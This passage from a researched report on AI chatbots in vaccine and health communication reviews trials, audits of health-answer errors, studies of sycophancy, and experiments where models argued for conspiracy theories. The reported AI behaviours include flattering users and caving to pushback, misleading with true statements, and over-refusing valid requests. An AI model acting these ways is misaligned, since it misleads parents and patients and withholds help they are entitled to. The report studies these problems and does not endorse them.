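| Wang and colleagues (flu, not randomised) | Hong Kong | People in a separate survey | One month's access | GPT-4o with checked database | Uptake after three months | 33% v. 15% |

Whether a chatbot appears to work can depend on the control group. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, the usual-style chatbot raised intentions by 12 points compared with no message, but did about one point worse than the official materials. The second comparison matters more to a health service that already sends parents a good leaflet. The Chinese trial had no such comparison, so nobody knows how many parents would have booked if the researchers had sent them a good web page every four days.

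Practical help probably explains more of the differences in uptake than the quality of the conversation. The chatbots in Argentina and in the pneumococcal trial helped people work out where to go and what to do, and the Chinese chatbot could answer questions about clinics and booking. Sehgal and colleagues instructed GPT-4o only to encourage vaccination. Their trial did show American parents a link for booking at a pharmacy, but hardly anyone clicked on it, so a link alone is unlikely to be enough. The models in these trials are now old, and newer ones may argue better, but better arguments would not make more appointments available.

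Help with booking is useful only to people who are at least open to a vaccine. Nearly three-quarters of the Chinese parents were already willing to vaccinate, whereas most parents in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues thought they probably would not. In the pneumococcal trial, 62% of participants had no plans to have the vaccine, but 88% had received at least three doses of COVID-19 vaccine, so most had probably not thought about the pneumococcal vaccine rather than decided against it.

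The Chinese team may get to test its chatbot on parents who are more hesitant about the vaccine. *New AI chatbot parents improves HPV vaccine uptake*, a news release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports that the researchers are working to introduce the chatbot in Japan, where hesitancy about the HPV vaccine has long been a problem. If it worked in China mainly by helping willing parents follow through, it should have a smaller effect in Japan.

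### An AI or a person's own clinician

None of these studies compared an AI with the person's own doctor or nurse. The comparison groups got leaflets, videos, links, unrelated conversations or nothing new. The results therefore can't show whether a parent who has both a trusted doctor and a chatbot should rely on one rather than the other for vaccine advice.

The review *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots* describes a trial that used an AI chatbot to interest adolescent men who have sex with men in PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. The chatbot led to fewer clinic appointments and less use of the medicine than outreach by the young men's peers. This result may not apply to vaccines, because peers are a different kind of trusted messenger from doctors, and PrEP involves continuing treatment rather than a few injections.

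University of Maryland researchers plan to test an HPV chatbot in settings that include paediatricians' offices in Baltimore, after an online trial comparing it with a CDC pamphlet (University of Maryland, *UMD researchers will use AI to help boost HPV vaccine confidence*). A clinic trial could show what a chatbot adds to a visit with a doctor. Testing whether it could replace the doctor's advice would also require a group that used the chatbot without discussing the vaccine at the visit, which would be hard to justify while the evidence for chatbots is this uncertain.

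For now, researchers are mostly developing AI that works alongside clinicians. ClaraEdu already passes on families' questions, and Penn Engineering reports that Sehgal and colleagues hope to test chatbots that book appointments, send reminders and communicate with clinicians. Assistants like these could help people who already have a doctor they trust. People without one would also need the assistant to find them a clinician, and many have no insurance to pay for the visit.

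## Errors and sycophancy in AI health answers

The chatbots in the vaccine trials had help, such as instructions to encourage vaccination or a database that experts had checked. An ordinary assistant lacks this help when a parent asks it whether the MMR vaccine causes autism.

### How often the answers are wrong

In April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues reported in *BMJ Open* that about half of chatbots' answers to health questions were problematic, meaning they could plausibly steer an ordinary reader towards an ineffective treatment, or cause harm if followed without professional advice. According to HealthDay (2026), 30% of the answers were somewhat problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic.

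These figures describe old chatbots answering unusually hard questions. Tiller's team tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok in February 2025, 14 months before publication. They asked each chatbot 50 questions worded to push it towards misinformation. According to *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a news release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, the researchers accept that this wording may have made bad answers look more common than they are. One question, quoted in The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*, asked how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits.

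Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, drew 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The other nine were replies to closed questions, which often had one correct answer. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Medical writing is far more consistent about MMR and autism than about diets, so a direct question about that myth is probably among the safer ones to ask.

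Small studies of newer chatbots give mixed results. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury. Eight contained something inaccurate or misleading: four from Copilot, four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. None of the 44 was potentially harmful. But few myths circulate about wrist injuries, so this was an easier test than Tiller's.

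References remain a weakness of AI health answers. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references and between 10% and 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A parent may therefore be unable to check an answer by following its sources.

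### Missing advice

An answer can be fully accurate and still leave out what the patient most needed to know. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that counts such omissions. The latest version covers 20 language models and four AI tools made for clinicians, with most of the testing done in May and June 2026.

The researchers used 100 cases based on real messages in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. For each case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions by how much good or harm they would do. Each AI system then wrote a plan, and grading software compared the plan with the ratings.

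Following an AI system's plan exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst system's plan. The tools for clinicians, which search medical sources before answering, did better than general-purpose models.

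Some of these omissions may be artefacts of strict grading, because the software often penalised a plan for implying an action without stating it. But an error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it that way. The cases also came from doctors, who know which details matter. A patient may leave out a symptom that would change the answer, and Wu and colleagues found that altering even irrelevant details of a case made every system do worse.

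They also ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist doctors wrote plans for the same cases. The doctors did better with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources alone, but still scored below leading models working by themselves, partly because they left out good suggestions the AI had made. The study compared written plans, so it does not show that patients would be better off with the AI.

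### False claims from doctors' notes and private clinics

Patients often paste a doctor's letter into an AI assistant and ask what it means. A February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested what happens when the letter contains a mistake. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a news release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, says they added one made-up recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. The researchers also tested health myths from Reddit.

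In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports on a test of 20 AI models using 3.4 million prompts. The models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in clinical notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit. GPT-4o, released in 2024, accepted the fewest overall (10.6%), while a small version of Google's Gemma 3 accepted more than 60%. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives the number of models as 20, but Mount Sinai's release mentions only nine.

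Medical style does not fully explain the gap between 46.1% and 8.9%, because the Reddit claims were common myths that many websites rebut, while the researchers had invented the errors in the notes. They made a cleaner comparison by adding a sentence to the same claim. The models accepted claims more often when the prompt attributed them to a senior clinician, and nearly 20 percentage points less often when it said that many people supported them. A doctor's title therefore makes language models, like patients, more likely to accept a claim, and a parent who writes "my doctor told me" before a myth may be less likely to get it corrected.

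Businesses can also influence an assistant through the web pages it finds. Researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy (Simon Fraser University, *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice*, 2026). Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4% led to companies selling treatments and only 3.7% to government or other public institutions. Companies accounted for 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 8% from DeepSeek, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok. The November 2026 release does not give the model versions.

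About one in six of the company links went to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that the researchers had not asked about. They suspect these clinics wrote pages about stem cells just to appear in searches.

The researchers counted links rather than errors, and an answer can link to a clinic while correctly describing its treatment as unproven. Good links also do not guarantee good answers, since Grok linked to the fewest companies in this study but gave more highly problematic answers than chance would predict in Tiller's audit, although the two studies probably tested different versions of Grok.

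None of these studies followed patients to see what they did with the answers. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors treated him for days before learning that he had used ChatGPT, and they never saw the conversation. DeVerna and colleagues argue that most such harms leave no record that a doctor or researcher could find, so nobody knows how common they are.

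### Why assistants agree with people

Sycophancy can lead an assistant to give a wrong answer even when its training data contain the right one. It arises partly because the people whose ratings help train the assistant can easily tell whether a medical answer is pleasant to read but may not know whether it is correct.

Even a slight preference for agreement among raters can make an assistant much more likely to agree with false beliefs. If 55% of raters' choices favour the reply that agrees with a user's false belief, the odds in favour of agreement are 55 to 45, or about 1.22. In a standard mathematical model of this training, the assistant's own odds of agreeing are multiplied by 1.22 raised to a power, which is larger the harder the developer pushes for high ratings. With a power of 10, the multiplier is about 7.4, so an assistant that had agreed 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) would now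 agree about 65% of the time (odds of about 1.86).

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five commercial assistants they tested. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites this as a sign that sycophancy comes from how developers train these models rather than from a quirk of one product. Its example is a person with an irrational fear of having caught HIV from a door handle. A sycophantic assistant may go through unlikely scenarios in a soothing tone, which treats the fear as reasonable.

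In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. The company later explained that it had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened a different part of the training, which had limited sycophancy.

Training an assistant to sound friendly can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the AI's replies in real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then further trained five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on these conversations.

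Across four sets of questions, the warmer models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than that of the original models, and on medical exam questions it was 8.6 points higher. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief, and 11.9 when they said they were sad. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.) The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives the example of the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

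Further training alone does not explain the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, blunt replies instead, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Except for the smallest, the warm models also did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they had mostly kept the ability to answer correctly.

However, the warm replies included both sympathy and validating language, so the training may have taught the models to agree with people as well as to be kind to them. Many doctors are both kind and accurate, and the study shows only that one way of making a model warmer reduces its accuracy, not that every warm assistant must be less reliable.

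### Testing for sycophancy

Researchers test for sycophancy by changing how a user asks a question while keeping the facts the same. The table shows how the main methods would apply to the MMR–autism myth.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Leading question | "Isn't it true that the MMR vaccine can cause autism?" |
| Stated belief | "I think the MMR vaccine made my nephew autistic. Did it?" |
| Pushback | "I don't think that's right," after a correct answer |
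| False premise | "How soon after the MMR shot does autism usually appear?" |

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that false premises easily misled five language models. The researchers wrote 50 requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs, such as a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini went along with all 50, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models went along with 47. The larger Llama 3 model rejected only 21. Earlier tests had shown that all five models could match the drug names almost perfectly. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better.

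In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five downloadable models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, running 1.2 million trials. The models endorsed a false claim 2.5% of the time when the user included it in the original question, and gave in 7.0% of the time when the user raised it only after a correct answer. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the second excludes conversations in which the model got the first answer wrong.

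Pushback succeeded 9.0% of the time when users claimed to be doctors, compared with 5.1% for laypeople. Citing fake sources made the models more likely to accept a false claim in the original question, but less likely to give in to pushback. Ping and colleagues examined the reasoning that some models write out before answering, and found closer scrutiny of the fake evidence when the model had already given an answer.

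The models gave in to pushback at rates from 0.4% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B also graded all the answers, including its own, but its grades closely matched those of human raters in a sample.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models, including those behind the free versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers gave the models 1,391 medical cases, written in the patient's voice, and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. Another model then played the patient and pushed back three times without adding any new symptoms. In most conversations, the patient insisted on a particular wrong diagnosis, which was sometimes close to the correct one, sometimes unrelated, and sometimes a disease the researchers had made up.

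On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was close to the correct one. The table shows results for the two free models, along with Google's Gemma and a version of Gemma with extra medical training. The first and third columns of figures are for wrong diagnoses close to the correct one.

| Model | Changed its top diagnosis | Adopted an invented disease | Accuracy lost on exam cases |
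|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% | about 12 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% | about 12 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% | 17 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 32 points |

The free models seldom adopted the diagnosis the patient suggested, but they often dropped their own for a third. Even when patients expressed only mild doubt and suggested no alternative, the nine models changed their top diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average. They also gave up many diagnoses to which they had assigned the highest possible confidence, from 27% for MedGemma to 94% for the smaller of two Llama models.

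A model can be right to change its diagnosis when a patient doubts it, since the doubt is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong, and in the hardest cases the first answer often was wrong. But on the exam cases, every model became less accurate after the patient pushed for a wrong diagnosis. Manoranjan and colleagues had turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the results don't show whether reasoning would have made the models less likely to change their answers or better at justifying giving in to the patient.

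Neither of these larger tests focused on vaccine myths. Ping and colleagues used questions with settled answers from US National Institutes of Health websites, so their lower rates probably better predict what would happen when a parent asks about MMR and autism. A parent asking whether a child's rash is a reaction to the vaccine is more like the simulated patients.

### How much a sycophantic answer should change a belief

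The Bayesian model used earlier for doctors and health agencies also applies to AI assistants. Suppose that when a user seems to believe a claim, an assistant denies it 60% of the time if it is false and 50% of the time if it is true. After a denial, a listener who was 50% sure of the claim should be 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.30), or about 45%, sure of it. The table compares this assistant with the reliable doctor from the earlier example and with an assistant that rejects almost every worry about vaccines.

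| Source | Denies myth if false | Denies myth if true | Belief after denial | Belief after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable doctor | 95% | 10% | 10% | 95% |
| Sycophantic assistant | 60% | 50% | 45% | 56% |
| Assistant that rejects almost every worry | 95% | 90% | 49% | 67% |

A user who knew all this would learn little from the sycophantic assistant but would not be badly misled by it. The danger is greater for someone who thinks the assistant is as reliable as the doctor. If the assistant agrees with the myth, that person's belief in it will rise from 50% to 95%, when it should rise only to 56%.

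Some agreeable assistants are still informative when they disagree. For example, an assistant that goes along with users unless a claim is plainly false might deny a false myth 40% of the time and a true claim only 2% of the time. Its agreement would be weak evidence that a claim is true, but a denial should lower a user's belief in the claim from 50% to about 5%.

People may still prefer the less informative assistant. Suppose users who believe a claim rate a reply 8 out of 10 if it agrees with them and 5 if it contradicts them. If the claim is false, a source as reliable as the doctor would average about 5.2, while the sycophantic assistant would average 6.2. Users cannot reward accuracy they cannot check, so a developer who relied on these ratings would choose the less reliable source.

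*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a preference for sycophantic models in experiments on personal conflicts. Participants who talked with a sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again than those who talked with a less agreeable one. They also became less willing to repair the conflict. Personal conflicts, unlike questions about vaccines, may have no correct answer that people can find out later. But if the preference carries over to health, high trust in an assistant could partly reflect how often it agrees with people.

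Warning people about AI sycophancy may not be enough. Manoranjan and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning labels changed how people saw a sycophantic AI but not how much it influenced them.

Manoranjan and colleagues describe Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025, after consulting an AI, he came to believe that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. Two doctors who had written a study that the AI cited told the family that the AI was wrong. Riley still refused treatment until it was too late, and he died of the cancer. This case doesn't show how often this happens, or whether Riley would have accepted treatment without the AI.

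Sycophancy is also one more possible reason why KFF found more belief in vaccine myths among weekly AI users.

### Reducing sycophancy without dismissing real concerns

Developers can reduce sycophancy with fairly simple changes. Chen and colleagues told the models that they could refuse a request and reminded them to recall the facts about the drugs before answering. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then rejected 47 of the 50 illogical requests and explained why. This works only if someone writes the right reminder in advance, so the researchers also trained two models on 300 examples of illogical requests and suitable refusals. After this training, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs, up from 12.

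Giving a model the correct answer to consult, as a search of medical sources might do, also helps. In the trials by Ping and colleagues, this cut the rate at which models endorsed a false claim in the original question from 3.7% to 1.3%. It helped less against pushback, where the rate fell only from 7.8% to 6.3%.

The two free models were the least likely of the nine to adopt a patient's false diagnosis, which suggests that developers have made progress. But the comparison cannot show what they changed, and many of the other models were smaller or older.

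A model that resists false claims may also refuse valid requests. After extra training, one model in the study by Chen and colleagues complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests, and the other with 12. The researchers say this was not over-rejection, because the models still mostly complied and gave reasons when they refused. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate, but refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious fault in a health assistant. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, a medical model called MediPhi accepted none of the false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

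Some worries about vaccines are well founded. The MMR vaccine occasionally causes a fever that brings on a seizure, and children with severely weakened immune systems should not have it. An assistant that treated every worry as a myth could give those children's parents dangerous advice. Its denials would also be nearly worthless, like those of the distrusted health agency in the earlier example.

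A test that measures only how often a model accepts false claims will miss this fault. Researchers would also need to include true concerns and count how often the model dismisses them.

Assistants can sound too certain even when their answers are broadly right. The chatbots in Tiller's audit gave few caveats and declined to answer only two of 250 questions. Researchers quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said clinicians keep several possible diagnoses in mind as they learn more, whereas language models "collapse prematurely into single answers". DeVerna and colleagues note that a model may give outdated advice as confidently as settled facts, which matters for recently changed vaccine schedules.

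Exaggeration can make a true message misleading. In *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) discussed AI answers on vaccines and other topics with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public. The problems they identified included overstating a treatment's benefits or risks, giving the same answer to people with different needs, and putting less important points first. The groups were too small to show how common each problem is.

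If an assistant tells a parent that the MMR vaccine has no side effects and the child then runs a fever, the parent has good reason to doubt its other answers.

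## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

An AI assistant can give a parent accurate answers without flattery and still influence them in a way they would resent if they understood it. Rational persuasion offers people reasons they can examine and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses or subverts their reasoning. The extremes are easy to tell apart, but much health communication falls between them, including several methods used in the trials of vaccine messages and chatbots.

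### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, updated 2026) describes several kinds of account, each of which seems to misclassify some familiar tactic.

The simplest definition of manipulation, influence that bypasses reason, is too narrow. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking would clearly qualify, if such messages worked. But hardly anything else bypasses reason so completely, since even the target of a guilt trip still thinks about what to do. Widening the definition to any influence that isn't rational makes it too broad, because a graphic film about texting while driving or a job applicant's suit would then count as manipulation.

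*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately steers a person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide, and the person doesn't know this and could not easily find out. People who do find out feel "played". A nutrition label is not manipulative by this definition, because it helps shoppers think about what they are buying. Putting the healthiest food at eye level in a cafeteria may be manipulative, because the arrangement is meant to work without people noticing.

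Nagging and peer pressure are difficult cases for the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because they are done openly. Susser and colleagues suspect that such tactics are usually failed attempts at hidden influence, and argue that people who notice an influence can take it into account. But people can notice pressure and still give in to it. A parent may know exactly why a teenager keeps mentioning a new phone, and buy it anyway.

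The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers accounts based on weakness or pressure. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, a definition that fits nagging well. The bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who doubts a doctor's advice but takes the drug because refusing would upset the doctor. The patient could say no, so this isn't coercion, but the doctor hasn't persuaded them either. It is hard to say what counts as a weakness. Other people can exploit a parent's fear for a child, but that fear is also a good reason to listen to a doctor.

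On a trickery account, manipulation means getting someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion out of proportion to the facts, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. This account is the most useful for judging health messages because it allows appeals to emotion as long as the emotion is in proportion to the facts. The philosophical paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects the account but acknowledges that it avoids the counterexamples to accounts based on hidden influence or bypassing reason.

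Open pressure is a problem for the trickery account because it can manipulate people without giving them any false idea. Defenders of the account also disagree about whose standard decides what is faulty. A campaigner who sincerely believes that vaccines cause autism manipulates the parents they frighten if the standard is the evidence, but not if it is the campaigner's own beliefs.

### Doubtful cases in health communication

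A health service might show parents a video of a mother describing her baby's hospital stay with measles. The story is true and openly persuasive, but it is manipulative if the fear it arouses doesn't fit the risk. During a local outbreak, the parents of an unvaccinated child may be less afraid than they should be. If nobody nearby has measles, one vivid case can make the danger seem closer than it is. A true story about a child who had a seizure after the MMR vaccine could likewise leave parents far more afraid of the vaccine than the risk warrants. Saying how common each outcome is would make either story fairer.

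Leaving out a rare side effect is harder to judge, because every message leaves something out. A doctor with one minute might not mention the small risk of a seizure after the MMR vaccine. If the only reason is lack of time, and the parent can ask questions or take home a leaflet, this is hardly manipulation. If the doctor keeps quiet because the parent might refuse the vaccine, that is hidden influence, because the parent loses a fact they would have weighed and has no way of noticing. It is also trickery if the parent goes home thinking the vaccine has no serious side effects, even though everything the doctor said was true.

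Presumptive wording, in which a doctor announces that a vaccine is due, may work partly because refusing a doctor is awkward. If so, it resembles the example from Faden, Beauchamp and King. Supporters can reply that a doctor has to raise the subject somehow, and that any wording will have some influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of argument by pointing out that passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

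A better defence of presumptive wording is that the announcement is true and tells parents what the doctor recommends. The defence fails if the doctor dismisses their questions.

The Chinese HPV chatbot offered parents a "nurse" persona. A warm manner is no more manipulative in a chatbot than in a receptionist. The title "nurse" is more of a problem, because it suggests training and a professional duty that software lacks. Parents who understand this are only choosing a style of answer, but others may give the advice more weight because they believe the chatbot has that training and duty.

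Tailoring can mean answering the worry a parent has typed, as a good doctor would, or exploiting data the parent never knowingly gave. Susser and colleagues see little wrong with showing a doctor's contact details to visitors to a health website. They would condemn a psychiatrist's advertisement shown only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they were thought to feel worst. A vaccine chatbot that messaged anxious parents in the middle of the night would be manipulative for the same reason, even if its messages were accurate.

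A parent might also ask how to bring down a child's fever and mention in passing that they refused the MMR vaccine because they feared it would cause autism. A long rebuttal from the assistant would not be manipulation under any of these accounts, because it is open, rational argument, but giving it can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments about another person's own decision after hearing that the arguments are unwelcome, which is too much influence even though it isn't manipulative.

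An unrequested correction is easier to justify when the myth affects the answer. A parent who asks how to space out vaccines to avoid autism can't get good advice without learning that the premise is false. In the fever example, the assistant could say in one sentence that the evidence shows no link and offer to explain, as in motivational interviewing.

### Balanced and persuasive vaccine messages

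Health agencies may worry that admitting side effects and uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested this concern in April 2021 with UK adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. The 1,959 people in the two main groups each read one of two texts, neither of which named its source. The persuasive text, adapted from the National Health Service website, encouraged readers to get vaccinated and called the vaccines "safe and effective".

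The balanced text was nearly twice as long and presented vaccination as the reader's choice. It gave the results of a typical trial, the frequency of common side effects and the range of estimates for how well the vaccines worked. It also said that nobody knew how long protection would last and corrected myths about DNA and fertility.

On a seven-point scale, people rated the balanced text 5.39 for trustworthiness and the persuasive one 5.28, a difference that could have been due to chance. Intentions to get vaccinated did not differ significantly between the two texts either. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, but it could have missed a smaller one that would matter across a whole country.

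The effect depended on people's existing views of the vaccines, which they rated from 1 (most negative) to 7 (most positive) before reading. Those who scored below about 5.1 found the balanced text more trustworthy. The most sceptical also felt less angry while reading it and argued against it less in their heads. Only people above about 6.6, who made up 14% of the sample, found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy.

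The Bayesian model applied earlier to health agencies would predict something like this, because an agency that volunteers side effects and gaps in the evidence seems less likely to be hiding something worse.

A second experiment suggested that openness can make a message less persuasive. Kerr and colleagues gave 1,034 people either a persuasive or a balanced text about building a new nuclear power station. People rated the balanced text as more trustworthy (4.92 versus 4.70), but those who read the persuasive text supported the power station more. The researchers did not measure support beforehand, so the persuasive text may have raised support, or the balanced one may have lowered it.

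The two topics may have produced different results because the evidence differs. Most of the information about a vaccine that works well and rarely does serious harm supports having it. A power station has larger drawbacks, which a persuasive text can leave out. If that is the explanation, being open about drawbacks should reduce persuasion least when the advice is soundest.

Both vaccine texts said that serious side effects such as blood clots were extremely rare. The experiment therefore cannot show how people react when they learn that an agency concealed a serious side effect. It also measured intentions to get vaccinated rather than actual vaccinations.

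### Techniques that work for either side

AI can already change opinions better than skilled people can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with several groups, including elite debaters, on social and political issues. Four of the debaters had been world champions.

The methods that make AI more persuasive can also make it less accurate. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 language models in conversations with 76,977 people about 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The most effective instruction, to use facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive.

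When models made more claims, a larger share of them tended to be wrong. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's opinion most, and sent that one. Among open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

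They estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive methods would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. All the versions they tested averaged 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Maximizing persuasion would therefore produce nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The errors seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since training open-source models on examples of persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making them less persuasive. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) also found that models relied on facts and evidence, some of it inaccurate. In all three countries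 it covered, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the models information about each person added only about 0.4 points to their effect. Without it, the models could still respond to whatever people typed. If health conversations work the same way, a health service would lose little by not using personal profiles.

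Most of these models had no instruction to mislead anyone, so definitions of manipulation that require an intention to mislead fit them poorly. The philosopher Michael Klenk's account fits them better. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of it, manipulators choose a method of influence without caring whether it shows people good reasons. A developer who selects replies only for their predicted effect on opinion, without checking whether they are true, is careless in this way.

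Models can also argue for falsehoods when instructed to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a model instructed to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The models were free to lie, except in one experiment where GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate arguments. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

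| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

Without the accuracy rule, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. GPT-5.2, which is not in the table, mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and it lowered belief in them by 14 points. Developers have since released newer models, but the contrast shows that whether a model will mislead people depends on how its developer builds it.

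People could not rely on their impressions of the conversation to protect them from manipulation. In the experiment with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5). Their trust in AI also rose more after the model argued for a theory than after it argued against one.

The accuracy rule helped a great deal. Suppose half the people who set up chatbots wanted to promote false theories and half wanted to correct them. With the standard GPT-4o, users would end up an average of 0.5 points closer to the truth ((12.9 − 11.9) ÷ 2). With the accuracy rule, they would end up 3.2 points closer ((11.0 − 4.6) ÷ 2). Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model would not argue for the false theory.

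Even with the rule, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories, apparently by paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. A chatbot could do this with vaccines by listing real reports of children who fell ill after a shot but omitting how many fall ill in any week without one. It could also promote a vaccine by listing its benefits and leaving out its side effects. Fact-checking each sentence would not catch either omission.

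In the experiment with safeguards removed, a second conversation that corrected the model's false claims brought belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. That is encouraging, but a parent misled by a chatbot at home may never get a correction.

If the same techniques work for true and false claims, feeling convinced by a chatbot is weak evidence that it is right. This does not make factual argument manipulative, since honest people on both sides of a dispute use it. But to justify using a chatbot, a health service has to show not only that the chatbot changes minds, but also that its answers are accurate, leave out nothing important, and would change if the evidence did.

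### Should a health service try to persuade?

Supporters of active persuasion can argue that holding back harms people who did not choose the risk, such as children whose parents believe a myth and babies too young for the MMR vaccine, who depend partly on other people's immunity. People who spread myths rarely limit themselves to balanced information, so health services that do may persuade fewer people even when they are right.

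Persuasion reduces people's trust in a source when they think it would say the same thing regardless of the evidence. Officials can also be mistaken, and people will find it harder to notice errors if officials have bypassed their reasoning.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it leads them towards their own goals. A person who starts eating better because of hidden influence may be healthier, but no longer understands why they act as they do. The benefit could outweigh this harm, for example if manipulation were the only way to save someone in immediate danger, but Susser and colleagues expect such cases to be rare.

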